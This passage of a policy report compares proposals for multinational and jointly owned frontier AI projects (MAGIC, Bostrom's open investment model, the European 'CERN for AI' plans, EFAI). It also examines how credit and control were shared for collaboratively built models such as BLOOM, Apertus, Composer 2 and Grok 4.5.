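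These measures would give junior partners far more than Britain had, but they must work when the host most wants to defeat them. To run a model, the project has to make the model's weights usable somewhere. If that is on American soil, the US government might copy the weights or disable a partner's switch before the partner can use it. The switches would also be dangerous if any founder could use one alone, because a single country could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel.

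Putting MAGIC on a neutral site avoids giving the laboratory to one of the superpowers, but Singapore or any similar host would be vulnerable to pressure from both. The host would have to guard the most valuable laboratory in the world with a fraction of either superpower's military strength. If the site were seized, the other members would have no second laboratory, because the treaty would have made one illegal.

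### Bostrom's alternative: let the world buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership without creating a treaty organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several, so the model allows a monopoly but does not require one.

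In his example, a single American company issues shares that carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might offer the more powerful shares only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, and limit any one country to perhaps 20% of the total. The US government could help the company by restricting its competitors, or let several companies compete.

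Bostrom's main reason is practical. Courts and investors already understand company law, whereas governments would need years to negotiate a new treaty body and might need enormous sums to fund it. Existing labs would probably also rather keep running their own projects than compete for contracts from an international one. In June 2025 he thought the industry already roughly resembled his model. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 brought it closer.

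Shares would go mostly to the rich. Bostrom replies that a purely American government project could be even more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. This is a fair point against a national project, but not against Forethought's, which reserves some equity for countries that could never afford to invest.

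He also hopes that wide ownership would protect the project from seizure by its host country. Wealthy and politically influential Americans would own shares alongside foreigners, so they would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure. The company could keep some data centres and weights abroad. It could also give, say, nine countries a digital key each and design its American data centres to run only while at least four of those countries kept sending an approval signal. Stopping the work would then take at least six countries acting together. Forethought's project could use the same scheme for its own switches.

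The McMahon Act suggests that this protection would cover shareholders' money better than their access to the technology. Congress shut Britain out by banning the sharing of information, without confiscating anything. A similar law could prevent foreign investors from using the most powerful models while leaving them their shares and even their dividends. Bostrom recognises that a host government might restrict sales in this way, and that rivals such as China might keep their own projects as a precaution.

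He makes a strong point about monopoly, however. Neither a shared laboratory nor a satellite-style organisation stops anyone else from building AGI. Preventing that would take a separate agreement among all the capable countries, which looks unlikely. If relations improved enough to allow one, the same countries might also agree to stop their own work in favour of a company they could invest in. They might still prefer a treaty body, because it would have more legitimacy as a joint effort by governments and because foreign members' profits would not go first to the American tax authorities.

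### Who would be called the builder

Credit would be simplest to assign under MAGIC. Its own scientists would design and train the models in its own laboratory, so people would probably credit the treaty body. A host country such as Singapore would get no more credit than Switzerland gets for the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN. Individual scientists might also get very little. ATLAS can list about 3,000 authors on a paper, but MAGIC would have to keep some of its work secret, and published names would help foreign spies identify its staff. It would need a private record of who did what so that researchers who left could still prove their contributions.

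At least three parties could claim credit for a model built under Intelsat for AGI. The treaty body would own the model, the contracted company would design and train it, and the United States would hold most of the shares and half of the data centres. The original Intelsat shows that a name can determine who the public credits. People call the satellite launched in 1965 Intelsat's first, although Comsat had ordered it from a contractor before the treaty existed. But a communications satellite was a fairly anonymous product. If OpenAI's researchers built AGI under contract, journalists would find it hard to leave OpenAI out of the headline, and foreign governments would probably call it an American system whatever the treaty said.

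Choosing the company that would build AGI is one of the major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty, so the founders would also be deciding which lab became famous. The other labs might be reluctant to lend their best people. The project could reduce this problem by giving the model its own name and publishing which teams contributed, except where security required secrecy. Blame would be harder to assign than credit, because the treaty body might have immunity from national courts, and the company could reasonably object that governments had approved the release.

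Under open investment, people would credit the company, as they do now when they say that Google built Gemini. Foreign investors, such as a Norwegian pension fund with a 2% stake, would get profits and votes but hardly any of the credit. A government that wanted its scientists to share in the achievement would also have to get them jobs at the company.

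## Proposals for a frontier lab run by countries that have none

Some proposals would help countries that have no leading lab build one together to compete with American and Chinese companies at the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Unlike MAGIC and Forethought's plan, which would each give one project a monopoly, these proposals would leave existing labs free to continue.

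*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) expresses the fear behind these proposals most clearly. A country that relies on foreign AI could lose access to it, expose sensitive data or face worse terms of trade, but a country that avoids it could fall behind economically and militarily. The risk of losing access looked more real in June 2026, when Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reported that two of Anthropic's models had been temporarily offline for foreign nationals, and that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages at the White House's request.

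### The Centre for Future Generations' plan for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed two-part plan for a European lab. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) sets out the main components, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, January 2025) gives the institution's design.

The lab's mission would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. Juijn and colleagues would have it run between three and ten research programmes at once on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. They don't think Europe should try to beat American companies by using the same methods. Under the 2025 plan, the lab would accept a failure rate of around 90% if the successes were important enough, and would reserve at least a quarter of its resources for basic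 research.

Petropoulos and colleagues chose the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research partnerships. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the European Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation could take years. A Joint Undertaking can also accept private money, sell products and pay competitive salaries. However, EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules, and EU auditors found that it had managed to recruit only 21 more people in 2023, for a total staff of 36.

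Each member country would have one political representative on the lab's board. A country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CERN, by contrast, gives each member state one vote, as Chatham House notes. The board would appoint an executive director to choose the other managers and run the lab day to day. It would also appoint two groups of independent experts, one to check that the lab kept to its mission and the other to advise on scaling up and releasing models. Juijn and colleagues would look for a respected scientist to attract researchers, and would probably hire the head of infrastructure from a large technology company.

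The founders would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. Full members could lose their votes or membership for serious misconduct, such as passing technology to outsiders.

The lab would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and put them on no more than five campuses. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues expected this to match the leading companies by 2026. They estimated the costs over three years as follows.

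| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The staff budget would pay for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. The energy figure looks too high, because the plan's own assumptions about power use and prices give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. A bigger problem is that AI chips last about four years, so members would face another large bill soon after the first three years.

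Juijn and colleagues would match security to the sensitivity of the work, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Open research would need only level 1 or 2, rising to level 3 or 4 for the most capable models. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best state hackers, but not their highest-priority ones. A lab competing with both the United States and China would presumably be a target of some high-priority operations, and Juijn and colleagues accept that it might eventually need level 5.

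Companies could advise the lab but not vote on its decisions. They could pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, or buy licences to run its models for customers. Member countries might hold shares and receive dividends. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, adds that members could use the lab's data and research. The shares are supposed to favour smaller countries while still rewarding larger ones for investing more, but none of these proposals gives a formula for allocating them.

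### The Oxford blueprint

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers. They want a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They leave the membership open and mostly discuss possible contributions by type of resource rather than by country.

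Most of the computing power listed for the proposed lab is in the EU. Germany has Jupiter, a supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and France was preparing another called Alice Recoque. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Partners could share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, since this kind of data is expensive and usually private. Each country could contribute money, computing power, data or people, and its rights to use the models might depend on how much it gave.

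The economic case for a joint lab is that countries can save a great deal by sharing the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. The cost of answering questions rises with the number asked, so each country can pay for its own users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable, and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with their own figure of $1.1 billion. If he was right, a partnership that budgeted on their figures would need several times more money than it had planned for. It would also need money for experiments and failed runs.

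Supporters reply that the partnership need not match its rivals' spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. The partnership could concentrate on new algorithms and on reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can use AI widely. This is plausible, but a richer company could copy any algorithm the partnership published and run it on more chips.

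Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to return. They also mention that Meta had plenty of computing power and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. A new public lab could easily have the same problem.

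Abecassis and colleagues call a partnership the only viable option for countries that want both sovereignty and frontier AI at a manageable cost. The main alternative is to use models with published weights. Abecassis and colleagues say some of these are only about three months behind the best closed models, though elsewhere they put the lag at more than six months. Either lag would matter little to a tax office. It would matter more for cyber defence, because an attacker with a newer model might find weaknesses first. Their strongest argument is that governments may stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. Countries that had relied on published models would then have to start their own lab from much further behind.

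### Airbus and CERN as precedents

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as evidence that countries can build advanced technology together. CERN supports their case for sharing a machine that no member could afford alone, but CERN has no commercial rivals to stay ahead of.

Airbus is a better precedent for competition. It began in 1970 as a consortium of French and German aircraft makers, which Spanish and British companies later joined. Governments lent it money to develop its aircraft. Britain made the wings, Germany made much of the fuselage and France assembled the first airliners in Toulouse. People in each country could see what it had contributed, and passengers called the plane an Airbus.

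An AI model is harder to divide in this way, because pre-training produces a single set of weights. The countries could still divide the data, the safety tests and the later adaptation for different uses. Time is a more serious problem. Airbus did not become a single company until 2001, or deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that an AI partnership would have to be much quicker than its precedents. Airbus is encouraging evidence that governments can help create a strong competitor over several decades, but it doesn't show that they could do so in five years.

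### One central lab or many sites

In April 2024, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors had proposed a different institution, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), in *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). Research Professional News reported that EDIRAS would give publicly funded researchers the facilities to use AI in their work. According to Times Higher Education, the advisers were worried that even public laboratories depended on a few American and Chinese companies for computing power.

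Science|Business reported criticism that the proposal was too narrow and too spread out, and that it had no concrete budget. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, was among those who objected to a distributed institute. The two sides partly wanted different things. A thousand chemists and biologists who each need a modest amount of computing can work well on machines in different countries, but a team training one enormous model needs far more chips working together.

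Juijn and colleagues give two reasons for centralising that work. Chips have to exchange data quickly during training, so spreading them across many countries wastes much of their capacity. Skilled people are also scarce and learn from working near each other. The first reason has become less convincing as methods for training across several sites have improved. A year later, Abecassis and colleagues called the advantage of concentrating chips marginal, but they still wanted only a few core sites, mainly to bring enough talented people together.

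The 2025 version of the Centre's plan is a compromise. Open programmes would pay universities and companies across Europe to do research for five to seven years, while in-house teams at a central site would train the largest models and handle sensitive work. This would give more countries a reason to pay, but those without the central site would mostly host the less important work.

### What the EU has launched

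In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources in the manner of CERN. In February 2025 she announced €200 billion for gigafactories, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's own commitments at just over €20 billion, so the larger sum presumably includes private investment. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might therefore be excluded.

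The EU has since supported two projects that come closer to a shared lab. On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, which includes Germany's Fraunhofer research network. The consortium won up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

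That is a small amount for a frontier project. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's machines in 2024, and Jupiter has added 24,000, so 2.5% would be about 1,400 chips. Domyn already had its own cluster of 5,760 chips, according to Clubic, so it probably owned more computing power than it won. *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral, 2026), a newsletter article, points out that the Commission chose only one winner and has no fallback if that winner fails.

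The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) looks more like the Centre's plan. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the Commission's support, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of states would own a non-profit lab, which would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time to them. Early work may include models that predict how physical scenes change, simulations and tools for science. The French presidency valued the first phase at over €1 billion, some of it in the form of computing time and engineering help. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of support over five years.

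The seven countries were also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is about 3% of the 400,000 chips in the Centre's plan, and the countries hadn't said whether they could group enough chips together for a very large training run. EFAI's announced resources are also only about 3% of the Centre's three-year budget. The gigafactories could supply enough chips if they opened as planned, but they would presumably have other customers.

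Even the full plan is small compared with what companies now spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). At that rate, they would spend the Centre's three-year budget of €31.5 billion in less than three weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the companies' equipment serves cloud customers and runs finished models. But a lab that had to match the leaders' hardware would still need far more than the Centre's budget.

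### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. Juijn and colleagues compare their budget to the EU's chip-making programme and suggest that governments could borrow the money together, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the research failed, the lab could recover some of the money by renting out its chips, though they would lose value every year. Abecassis and colleagues add that even a failed attempt would leave Europe with trained people, better data and useful infrastructure. This is a reasonable argument for some investment, but governments could probably get many of those benefits more cheaply without trying to reach the frontier.

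Public projects can also be slow. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, and that large scientific projects often go over budget. It concedes that adding AI chips in batches should be faster. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep politicians out of daily decisions and require managers to get the board's permission before adding layers of hierarchy. Programme directors would have three months to defend their plans before independent experts, then a lot of freedom. This might work well for research, but a board of about thirty governments could still take months to agree on releasing a risky model.

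Those governments may also expect jobs and contracts at home in return for their money. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that members would favour projects that helped their own industries. They recommend dividing powers as the European Space Agency does, with member states setting strategy and a director general running operations. But that agency also places contracts in its member countries roughly in proportion to their contributions, a practice a frontier lab would need to avoid. The original Intelsat treaty had a better rule, under which nationality counted only when bids were about equal.

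Keeping staff may be even harder. Juijn and colleagues report that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. A public lab could offer good salaries, a worthwhile mission and plenty of computing power. Chatham House observes that some researchers may not want to join a public body that lags behind the companies, so a lab that started slowly could find recruiting increasingly difficult. Hiring a few very well-known scientists first, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did, would help, but they would expect the chips to arrive soon.

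People who want to slow the AI race also object that a new competitor would give existing labs another reason to hurry, and that a lab built for sovereignty would be under pressure to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible lab would instead attract researchers and push its rivals to behave better. That would depend on whether the lab would delay a model when its member countries were already impatient. They also admit that most advanced chips come from American companies, so the US government could hold up the project by restricting sales.

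### How members and companies would share credit and control

The lab would clearly be the builder of any model its own staff designed and trained. Member countries would share the credit through the lab's name, much as Airbus's partners did, although the country hosting the main site would probably get more attention. Control would depend more on money. If votes were weighted by funding, France and Germany could have much more influence than Estonia over a model that all three described as European.

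Companies would play a larger role after training. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the lab publish the weights of safer models, license riskier ones to vetted companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself. The table lists the likely consequences.

| How the lab releases a model | Who can withdraw it | Whose name users would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Nobody | The lab's, or that of a company that adapted the model |
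| Licenses the weights to companies | Each company can withdraw its own version; the lab can end the licence | The company's |
| Runs the model itself | The lab | The lab's |

Licensing would bring in money without requiring the lab to serve millions of customers. But a company that held the weights could keep using them after its licence ended, and governments would have to go to court to stop it. The lab could insist that products name the model they were based on. Otherwise it would be like Lab A in the hospital puzzle, where the screen shows Lab C's name.

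The company Domyn leads the work on EUROPA, while the European Commission supplies computing time and sets conditions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the project would show that "we can match the best". If the model succeeds, she and Domyn will both have reason to claim credit. The Commission awarded computing time for only one year, so its control may end before its claim to credit does.

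A private builder can also be sold. Cohere, a Canadian company, bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's best-known AI companies, in April 2026. A government that paid such a company to build a national model would need a contract that kept the weights and the right to use them under public control after a sale.

EFAI's structure should prevent a takeover, because the lab's only planned shareholder is a consortium of states. Its researchers could still leave to start companies, and the founders hope they will when results are ready for the market. But at the launch, the founders hadn't decided how to license the lab's models, so it was unclear what researchers would be allowed to take to those companies.

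## AI models that several organisations have already built together

EUROPA won a competition that the European Commission opened only in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, and EFAI is even newer. Other groups of organisations have already finished models together. The best documented of these models is BLOOM, a 2022 language model that hundreds of researchers built on a French public supercomputer. More recent cases include university consortia, a coalition around a chipmaker, and a company that trained its own model on top of another company's.

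### BLOOM and its volunteers

BLOOM began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between three people. Thomas Wolf worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Stéphane Requena came from GENCI, the public body behind France's Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée from IDRIS, the computing centre that runs Jean Zay. Private companies were training most of the largest language models, and other researchers had no oversight of this. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that the three wanted to open this work to people outside the richest American labs.

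The BigScience project won a public grant of computing time. It used 384 AI chips for about three and a half months to train a model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, most of them apparently unpaid.

Participants organised themselves into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law. Each group had chairs, who met every two weeks and made sure other groups heard about decisions affecting them. Participants made decisions by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead. They lived on almost every continent, so they did much of this in writing.

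Ordinary participants could influence which languages BLOOM was trained on. Organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three fluent speakers of another language could then add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing of the text. BLOOM ended up with 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. But English made up about 30% of the data, and there was so little Swahili and Yoruba that BLOOM translated very badly between them.

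BigScience sought consensus, which was hard to combine with a fixed slot on a supercomputer. When a decision couldn't wait, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to settle it, and two of its employees managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked there, doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. Hugging Face therefore did part of a lead partner's job, though nobody had formally put it in charge. Only 24 participants answered a survey at the end, but most of them wanted a bit more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier.

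BigScience never became a legal entity. Setting one up would have taken too long, and employees of technology companies could join an informal project without asking several layers of management. But without legal status, BigScience couldn't pay anyone or buy licences for data, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. There was also no obvious body to answer for its model, BLOOM, which came out more than a month after BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022.

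### How BigScience shared the credit

The main paper, *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), gives "BigScience Workshop" as the author. Below that it names 35 major contributors, then lists people under nine types of work, from preparing the dataset to organising the project. Someone who did several types of work appears several times. Readers learn much more about what each person did than they would from an ATLAS paper, although the lists don't show how much anyone did within a task.

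Requena, Lavallée and Rémi Lacroix are all on the engineering list. Among the IDRIS staff, Akiki and colleagues thank Lacroix in particular. GENCI and IDRIS appear only as suppliers of the machine, as CERN does in an ATLAS paper.

Not everyone who registered for BigScience helped build BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365 people. Others may have contributed in ways that left no record, for instance by arguing against a bad idea in a meeting.

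Anyone can download BLOOM for free under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of harmful use. The restrictions also apply to models made from BLOOM, including by distillation. It isn't clear who would sue over a breach, since there was no BigScience organisation to do so. The project could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets it used. It had asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to train on their text.

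### Consortia in Switzerland and the EU

The Swiss model Apertus had a more compact team. Its 2025 technical report, *Apertus*, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, appeared under the name "Project Apertus". The three leads and all 17 members of the core team came from two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. The longer list of contributors covers ten institutions. The report lists two people from CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and two from the law firm Vischer as advisers. The law firm's involvement fits the project's aim of making a model that complies with the law.

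A consortium of universities and companies has released EuroLLM-22B, which covers all 24 official EU languages. The University of Edinburgh, one of the partners, says the others include Paris-Saclay University, the University of Amsterdam, Unbabel and Naver Labs. The consortium trained the model from scratch on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Neither "Apertus" nor "EuroLLM" includes a partner's name, which probably made them easier to agree on.

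OpenEuroLLM, a separate and broader project coordinated by Charles University in Prague, is still working towards its final models. Its members include supercomputing centres in Spain, Italy, Finland and Germany, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. The project started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million for building the models, about €20 million of it from an EU programme, according to Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap*. All Global News' *Open Source LLMs and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* reported that the coordinator, Jan Hajič, expected first versions by mid-2026 and final ones in 2028.

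Even with those members, the project has been short of compute. AI Sweden reports that in December 2025 the project became the first in AI to get strategic access to several of EuroHPC's machines at once. Three months later, Hajič said in an update from OpenEuroLLM (2026) that finding more compute for the final models was still a significant challenge. The centres serve many other scientists, so their membership doesn't guarantee the project enough time on their machines. A consortium that planned to compete with the leading labs would need to secure enough compute before it started.

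### Nvidia's coalition and the Nemotron name

On 16 March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition. DevStyleR lists its first members as Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab.

Mistral and Nvidia were to develop the first base model together and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members would contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge, mainly for post-training. Nvidia planned to share the model openly and use it as the foundation of its Nemotron 4 family.

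Nemotron is Nvidia's brand, so people who use a Nemotron 4 model may well think of it as Nvidia's, even though Mistral helped to build the base. Mistral could ask for its name to appear too, but an earlier model, Mistral-Nemotron, shows that a joint name doesn't establish who built a model. Nvidia's *Mistral-Nemotron Overview* says that Mistral produced the model and Nvidia optimised it, and a notice further down the page adds that the model "is not owned or developed by NVIDIA". The notice looks like standard wording for other companies' models. Still, Nvidia's brand is half the name of a model that Nvidia says it didn't develop, so a customer with a complaint would learn more from the notice than from the name.

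### Cursor's use of Moonshot's Kimi

One company can also build on another's model without the two working together. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2, a model it described as "frontier-level coding intelligence". Cursor did not mention in the announcement that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published.

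A developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic, which contained a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, soon confirmed it, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start. VentureBeat suggests two motives for the silence. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion partly because they saw it as a research company, and some American customers might have been wary of a Chinese base model.

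Moonshot didn't object. It said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It also said Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. But VentureBeat thought Cursor might initially have failed to meet the attribution requirements in Kimi's licence.

Cursor then gave a fuller account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). The team had compared possible base models on its own tests and picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. The team continued the model's pre-training on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, on problems resembling real sessions in Cursor's product. Only Cursor's team signed the report. In a blog post, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanked the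 people behind Kimi K2.5 in the same sentence as the makers of three software tools.

How much credit Moonshot deserves depends on the measure. Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's training. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same version of Kimi. This time Cursor named the base openly and put its own share of the compute at 85%. Moonshot's contribution had not changed, but its share fell from about 25% to 15% because Cursor used more compute for its own training.

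Shares of compute also don't measure how hard a contribution would be to replace. VentureBeat argues that Cursor had few good alternatives from Western companies. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed, Google's largest open model had only 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's used about 5 billion at a time, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. If that is right, Moonshot has a stronger claim to credit than a supplier of ordinary chips, and a 15% share seems too low. But Moonshot had no say in what Cursor made, so it would be odd to hold it equally accountable for Composer's faults. Legislators have to make a similar distinction when they decide which duties fall on a company that modifies somebody else's model.

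Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) names Cursor as the maker of Composer 2.5 and adds that the base weights came from Moonshot. This takes one extra line, which Cursor could easily have included when it launched Composer 2.

### Grok 4.5, from two companies that were merging

While it was still using Kimi, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In July 2026 the two companies introduced Grok 4.5, presumably the result. SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor supplied trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) recording how programmers and AI agents work on code. This data came from users of Cursor's product, so SpaceXAI would have struggled to get similar data elsewhere.

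Descriptions of Cursor's role varied. Cursor wrote that it had trained Grok 4.5 "jointly with SpaceXAI". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as SpaceXAI's model, "trained alongside Cursor", and Engadget's headline said only that Cursor had helped. The model was named as part of SpaceXAI's existing Grok series, so most users would have had no reason to think of Cursor.

By then SpaceX had decided to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) expected the purchase to close in the third quarter, and Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". At that price, Cursor's owners had little reason to argue over the name. After the purchase, people will probably remember Grok 4.5 as the work of a single lab, although two companies trained it.

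### Who supplied what

The table compares six of these cases. OpenEuroLLM and the Nemotron Coalition appear as their organisers planned them.

| Case | Research lead | Compute | Money | Data | Named builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Working groups, with Hugging Face stepping in | GENCI and IDRIS | French public grant for compute; Hugging Face paid some staff | Participants chose the sources | BigScience |
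| Apertus (2025) | EPFL and ETH Zurich | CSCS | Mostly Swiss public money | Text available to the public | Project Apertus |
| OpenEuroLLM (from 2025) | Charles University coordinates | EuroHPC's supercomputers | €37.4 million, about half from the EU | The consortium, which will publish it | OpenEuroLLM |
| Nemotron Coalition's first model (announced 2026) | Mistral and Nvidia | Nvidia's cloud service | Presumably Nvidia, at least for compute | Coalition members add some for post-training | The coalition, under Nvidia's brand |
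| Composer 2 (2026) | Moonshot for the base, then Cursor | About a quarter Moonshot, the rest Cursor | Each company paid for its own training | Moonshot's for the base, then Cursor's | Cursor |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | SpaceXAI and Cursor | SpaceXAI | Presumably mostly SpaceXAI | Both, including Cursor's records of coding sessions | Usually SpaceXAI |

The publicly funded projects put a collective name on their models, and no partner seems to have tried to claim a model as its own. Their members mostly wanted publications, experience or a model in their own language, and could get these without owning the name. The companies' joint models carried the name of whichever company sold the product or owned the brand. Supplying compute doesn't explain who got the name, since SpaceXAI, GENCI and IDRIS all supplied it and only SpaceXAI got its name on the model.

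### How the models compared with the best single-lab models

BLOOM was roughly as good as OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size that Meta had built alone. Le Scao and colleagues tested both on English comprehension. BLOOM matched or beat OPT when the models were given one worked example, but generally did worse with none. This was a good result for a model trained on much less English. BLOOM was also better than OPT at summarising text in several languages.

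Some models in 2022 were stronger than OPT, however. Google had already announced PaLM, which was about three times as large, and OpenAI's Codex was much better than BLOOM at writing code. Meta's M2M-100, a specialised translation model, also beat BLOOM at translating English into French, scoring 43.8 to BLOOM's 34.2 on a standard measure.

The partners behind EuroLLM-22B say it equals or beats other models of similar size on multilingual tasks, but leading labs train far larger models. BLOOM was also compared with models in its own class.

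Composer 2.5 came closer to the frontier, though only in programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, judged that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for the previous version, but these figures need some caution because Cursor's engineers wrote the test from their own coding sessions and trained the model in the same software. They had a fair reason to write their own test, since its typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests. On public tests, Cursor claimed only that Composer 2 was comparable to the best systems.

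Grok 4.5 was probably the strongest general model of the group. Musk called it "Opus-class", and SpaceXAI's chart showed it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests. But Axios noted that Opus had recently stopped being Anthropic's top model family, so even on SpaceXAI's figures Grok 4.5 may have trailed the best model available. Handy AI reported that SpaceXAI did not publish the model's size and launched it without the usual document describing a model's tests and limits. These omissions made SpaceXAI's claims harder for outsiders to check.

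The builders of BLOOM and EuroLLM had far less computing power than the leading companies, and a single lab with the same resources would also have fallen behind, so these models are not good evidence that shared projects produce weak models. Grok 4.5 used at least fifty times as many chips as BLOOM, and much faster ones. The comparison with OPT suggests that involving hundreds of people did BLOOM little harm, but it may not have made the model much more capable. Akiki and colleagues think a far smaller group could have trained a multilingual model from existing data, and that the wider membership mattered because it brought in lawyers, social scientists and speakers of neglected languages.

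The success of Composer and Grok 4.5 is also weak evidence for merging the leading labs. Moonshot had finished Kimi before Cursor started work, so the two companies never had to agree on a design or trust each other with secrets. SpaceXAI and Cursor had to cooperate closely, but they were about to share an owner, so they had much less to lose by helping each other than labs that meant to remain competitors.

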